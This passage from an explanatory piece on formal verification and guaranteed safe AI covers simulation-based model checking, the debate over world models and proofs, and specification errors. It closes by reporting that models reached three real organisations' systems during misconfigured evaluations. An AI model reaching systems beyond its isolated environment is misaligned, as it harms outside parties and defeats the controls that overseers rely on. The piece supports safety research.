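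Engineers can also put the real language model into a simulation and estimate probabilities from random runs. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) tests this on a simulated population in which a language model controls one agent. Statistical model checking needed 20 runs, which took 8,917 seconds with the language model and about 2 seconds without it. At that rate, the 368 failure-free runs needed to show a safety probability of at least 0.99 would take about 46 hours. The estimate would also apply only to that language model and to the situations in the simulation.

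### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes proving the safety of AI systems in general, including very capable ones. The approach has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings; a specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model. In a UPPAAL study, these correspond to the environment model, the query and the checker.

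The best argument for proof over testing is that a capable AI system may behave differently in situations that no test included, whereas a proof would cover those situations if they are in the world model. The world model can also include uncertainty, so the result may be an upper limit on the probability of harm rather than a guarantee of no harm.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody can model the physical world well enough to extend them to the most important dangers. His case is strongest for biology. To prove that an AI-controlled machine never makes a harmful DNA sequence, engineers would have to predict what each sequence does in a human body, which is far beyond current simulations. They would also need accurate data about the initial conditions, and somebody would have to keep inspecting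 the machine to check that it still matches the proof.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, replied to Dickson and other critics in 2025. She argued that the approach does not need a complete model of the world, only one that is good enough for a particular use and accounts for its own uncertainty. The service robot supports her point, because its proof needs a limit on how fast people move but no theory of why they move. Her reply is less convincing for the DNA machine, because nobody knows such a simple limit on what an unfamiliar sequence can do. Under a cautious model, the machine would have to reject almost every new sequence. Engineers could instead prove that it rejects everything on a list of known dangers, but that proof would not cover new dangers.

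Writing a correct specification is also difficult, even where engineers can model the agent's surroundings. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which language models translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, produced valid syntax in 96.1 per cent of cases but the correct meaning in only 24.8 per cent, and the best specially trained model reached 34.2 per cent. A verifier would accept many of the wrong translations and prove something other than what was intended.

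Software environments are easier to describe than human bodies, but assumptions about them can also be false. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had reached the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations that should have been isolated from those systems. In a UPPAAL model of such an evaluation, isolation means that no edge leads from the test environment to the outside. Queries on the model therefore cannot reveal a real connection, so engineers have to test the boundary itself.
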